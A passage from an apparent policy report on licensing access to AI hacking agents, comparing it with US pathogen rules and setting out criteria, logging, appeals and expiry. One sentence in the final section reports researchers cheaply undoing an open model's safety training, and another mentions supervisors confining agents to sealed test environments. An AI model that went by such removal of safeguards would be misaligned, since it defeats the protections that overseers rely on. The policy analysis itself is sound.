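The register's main weakness is that publication is voluntary at first. Until a contract or a law creates the supervisor, a company can describe its decisions selectively and nobody can demand a fuller entry. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect much of what laboratories publish to be fluent, plausible and impossible to check. They disclose that three of the four of them work on tools for reviewing such decisions.

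### How the US licenses work with dangerous pathogens

The US already runs a two-tier system for another dual-use good. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may keep several dozen dangerous pathogens and toxins, including the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus.

A laboratory has to register before it may possess, use or transfer any of these agents. Registration lasts up to three years and covers only the agents, work and places the laboratory lists. The laboratory must also name an official responsible for compliance. The FBI checks everyone who will have access against statutory exclusions, such as a serious criminal conviction. Inspectors can arrive without notice and copy records.

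If the government refuses or revokes a registration, the laboratory has 30 days to appeal in writing. The appeal goes to the department that made the decision, which is a flaw, but the laboratory can go to court once the department gives its final answer. Officials may consider security evidence that the applicant never sees, but this doesn't prevent a review.

Anthropic's Red Team Access has rough equivalents of the registration and personnel checks, but no 2026 access program has a public inspector or an appeal that can go to court.

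The comparison between pathogens and software fails partly because software is easier to copy. Pathogens multiply, but growing and keeping them takes a laboratory and skilled staff. A thief who steals a model's weights can send perfect copies to any country, and an inspector who later checks the originals will find nothing missing. But while a model stays on its developer's computers, the developer controls it better than any laboratory controls a vial, because the developer can log every request and cut off a customer within seconds.

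The anthrax bacterium also stays the same from year to year, so a list of names works well. But hacking skill appears in each new general model, so an AI law would have to set a test score and retest every major release. The program registers only a few hundred laboratories, whereas Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need advanced security tools. Refusals would also do a different kind of harm, since a software maker that can't have a hacking agent may be attacked by somebody who has one, while a laboratory that is refused the Ebola virus loses a research project.

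### The parts of a formal scheme

OpenAI's entry criteria include an applicant's identity, risk and intended use, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general. The last criterion seems reasonable, but a small applicant can't tell how OpenAI weighs it. OpenAI also says that a purchase or contract doesn't guarantee access, which is a useful safeguard against selling places. Even the range of models covered by the US government's unpublished framework is unresolved, according to Conner (2026), *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

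A formal rule would set public criteria, based on criticality and maturity, that are clear enough for an outsider to use. It would also forbid developers to consider whether an applicant invests in them or resells their products. It could require developers to accept each other's approvals but not each other's refusals. Academics already face a patchwork of programs. *After the Award* (2026) lists ten through which researchers can get AI or the computing to run it, four of them from Anthropic.

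To check who is applying, the companies ask for identity documents and business records, and GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests only from approved internet addresses. No legal standard sets how thorough these checks must be. A US export rule from November 2026 could serve as a model. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau says the rule is meant to stop companies from evading limits on advanced chips by using data centres in other countries (BIS 2026).

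National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before going ahead. The rule covers chips, not models, but a law could put a similar duty on developers who sell access to a reserved agent.

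**Permitted purposes.** Both companies already limit customers to defensive work on systems they own or have permission to test, but they mostly take the customer's word for it. A formal rule could require customers to submit the system owner's written consent and the target's address before a live attack test, and the developer could then confine the agent to that address. Laboratories in the pathogen program similarly have to list their work and its locations in advance.

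**Logging.** Anthropic's 30-day default has exemptions, and OpenAI's access guide gives no period. A law could set one minimum retention period and let customers hold the records themselves, provided they couldn't alter them and an investigator with good cause could open them. The 2025 design suggests that developers could also analyse encrypted records without decrypting them, which would protect clients' secrets, but this method is less proven at the scale of millions of conversations.

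**Revocation.** Developers need to be able to cut off a suspicious user at once, and their contracts allow it. Users have little protection against mistakes. In August, OpenAI removed some individual users from Daybreak Blue because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not guarantee they would regain access.

In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a user describes losing access after more than a month of approved use, reapplying, and being told that their identity couldn't be verified or the account was ineligible. Support staff reportedly couldn't restore the earlier approval. Outsiders can't verify the story, but it fits OpenAI's published rules. A formal rule would allow immediate suspension but require the company to give a reason within a few days and restore access for anyone it removed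 by mistake.

**Reasons and appeal.** According to OpenAI's help page in August, support staff could not explain or override a verification result, and applicants could not retry or appeal. Anthropic is more generous in allowing a new application after seven days, but the same company decides again. A law could require a written reason for each refusal, review by a second person and then appeal to an independent panel, with a deadline for each step. Some reasons would have to be brief, because a detailed explanation could help a criminal pass the check next time, but the panel could see the full evidence in private.

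**Duties on the developer.** A developer's own staff can use its strongest agents without any of these steps. State laws require summaries of the risk, and the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed have no stated power to stop anything. Under a formal rule, the developer would be the first licensed user, subject to requirements for named staff, logs and entries in the decision register.

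Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that an outside supervisor could also prevent a laboratory from starting a very large training run, releasing a very capable model, or letting agents operate outside a sealed test environment. They propose paying the supervisor from a fund shared by all participating laboratories, so that no company could stop paying a supervisor it disliked.

A formal regime could set an end date for exclusivity, which the programs of 2026 lack. A law could make each restriction expire after six months unless a regulator published evidence that the capability was still rare. Six months falls within the four-to-seven-month lag that the UK's AI Security Institute measured for open-weight models. The restriction could also end early if a downloadable model matched the reserved one on the same hacking test.

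After expiry, every applicant who met the criteria would get access, with no invitation list and no limit on numbers. The company could still keep its safeguards for anonymous customers. The pathogen program reviews its list every two years, which would be far too slow for AI agents.

| Part | What exists in late 2026 | What is missing | What a formal rule would say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry criteria | Published evidence lists for some tiers | Clear weights; criteria for the government's partners | Public tests of criticality and maturity; no credit for commercial ties |
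| Identity checks | Documents, business records, security keys | A legal standard | Minimum checks, with records of ownership |
| Permitted purposes | Authorised defensive work | Proof that the customer may test the target | Owner's consent and target address before a live test |
| Logging | 30 days at Anthropic, with exemptions | A common period; access for investigators | Fixed minimum; customers may hold tamper-proof records |
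| Revocation | Immediate, at the company's discretion | Reasons; correction of mistakes | Suspend at once, explain within days, restore after errors |
| Reasons and appeal | New application at Anthropic; no appeal at OpenAI in August | Review by an outsider | Written reasons, then an independent panel with deadlines |
| Developer's own use | State risk summaries; voluntary evaluators | Checks like those on customers | Developer registers as a user; supervisor can halt listed actions |
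| End of exclusivity | Company's choice | Any date or test | Expiry after six months unless a regulator renews it |

### One refusal under both systems

In a hypothetical case, a company in Nairobi with 30 employees makes software that sets the doses on infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into patients' veins. Hospitals in nine countries use the software. The company wants an AI agent to attack a test pump to find out whether an intruder on a hospital's network could change a dose.

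Under today's arrangements, the company applies for OpenAI's Daybreak Red and Anthropic's Red Team Access, and both turn it down. If OpenAI still applies its August rules, the company can't ask why or appeal. It can apply to Anthropic again after seven days. If Anthropic takes two weeks to respond each time, which is its target, the two applications take 35 days (14 + 7 + 14). The company may spend that time fixing the wrong problem, because it can't tell whether Anthropic objected to its paperwork, its testers' qualifications or Kenya's laws.

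The company could instead use the public Fable model, which will look for flaws in the company's code but won't write the attack. An approved testing firm could do the work, if the company can afford one. An open-weight model costs little and needs no approval, but it is weaker, and nobody would log or supervise what the company did with it.

Under the formal design, the company applies once to a licensed checker that sells no AI models. The company rates high on criticality because patients could die if its software failed, and low on maturity because its engineers share one administrator password. On day 14 the checker refuses in writing, explaining that anyone who stole the shared password could use the agent. The company asks for a review, and the independent panel has ten days to answer.

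If the panel upholds the refusal on day 24, the company knows what to fix before it applies again. Meanwhile, it can use a testing service, in which an approved tester attacks the pump with the agent and hands over the findings. This gives the company most of the protection without holding the agent itself. The 2025 design has a similar scheme for the most dangerous models, in which a government or developer runs attack tests for organisations that can't have the model.

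The formal design would help the company much less if it were refused because of its country. The panel would have to apply any list of excluded countries in the law, so the company would learn the reason but couldn't change the result. A treaty could let Kenya's own regulator certify the company and oblige the US to accept the certificate. Washington would have to trust Kenya's checks, and its unpublished framework is no sign that it is close to sharing such decisions.

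The reviews would also need many expert staff. If 100,000 organisations applied, the checkers refused 10%, and a quarter of those refused appealed, the panels would hear 2,500 cases. Few people understand both hacking and medical equipment, and those who do could otherwise be repairing software.

### What a licence cannot control

A company can deny access only to its own models. A law could bind every developer in a country, so that a criminal rejected by Anthropic would face the same test at OpenAI, but it couldn't bind developers abroad. The scheme also wouldn't cover open-weight models, and building safeguards into those models doesn't solve this, because users can remove the safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of an open model with 70 billion parameters for less than $200 of computing.

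Toh and Jain accept that weights leak and that some developers will publish theirs regardless, and claim only that their tiers would make this rarer and more expensive. A country could forbid its own companies to publish very capable models, but that wouldn't stop foreign releases such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which came from China. The ban would also take free models away from the country's own defenders, while attackers could still download foreign ones.

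A government that licenses users may itself be a favoured user. The June order lets US officials use a powerful model before the trusted partners do. The National Security Agency, whose director decides which models qualify, has reasons to want some software flaws left unfixed, because it can use them. From at least 2012 it exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows with an attack called EternalBlue, and the flaw became public only in 2017. That year other attackers used EternalBlue to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted hospitals in Britain.

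The pathogen program has a milder version of this conflict. The CDC runs laboratories that need registration, so the Department of Agriculture inspects them. An AI law could similarly give licensing to a body outside the intelligence agencies and require government users to appear in the decision register. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let a government classify an entry's contents but not its existence. The public would then know that an agency had the agent, though not what the agency did with it.
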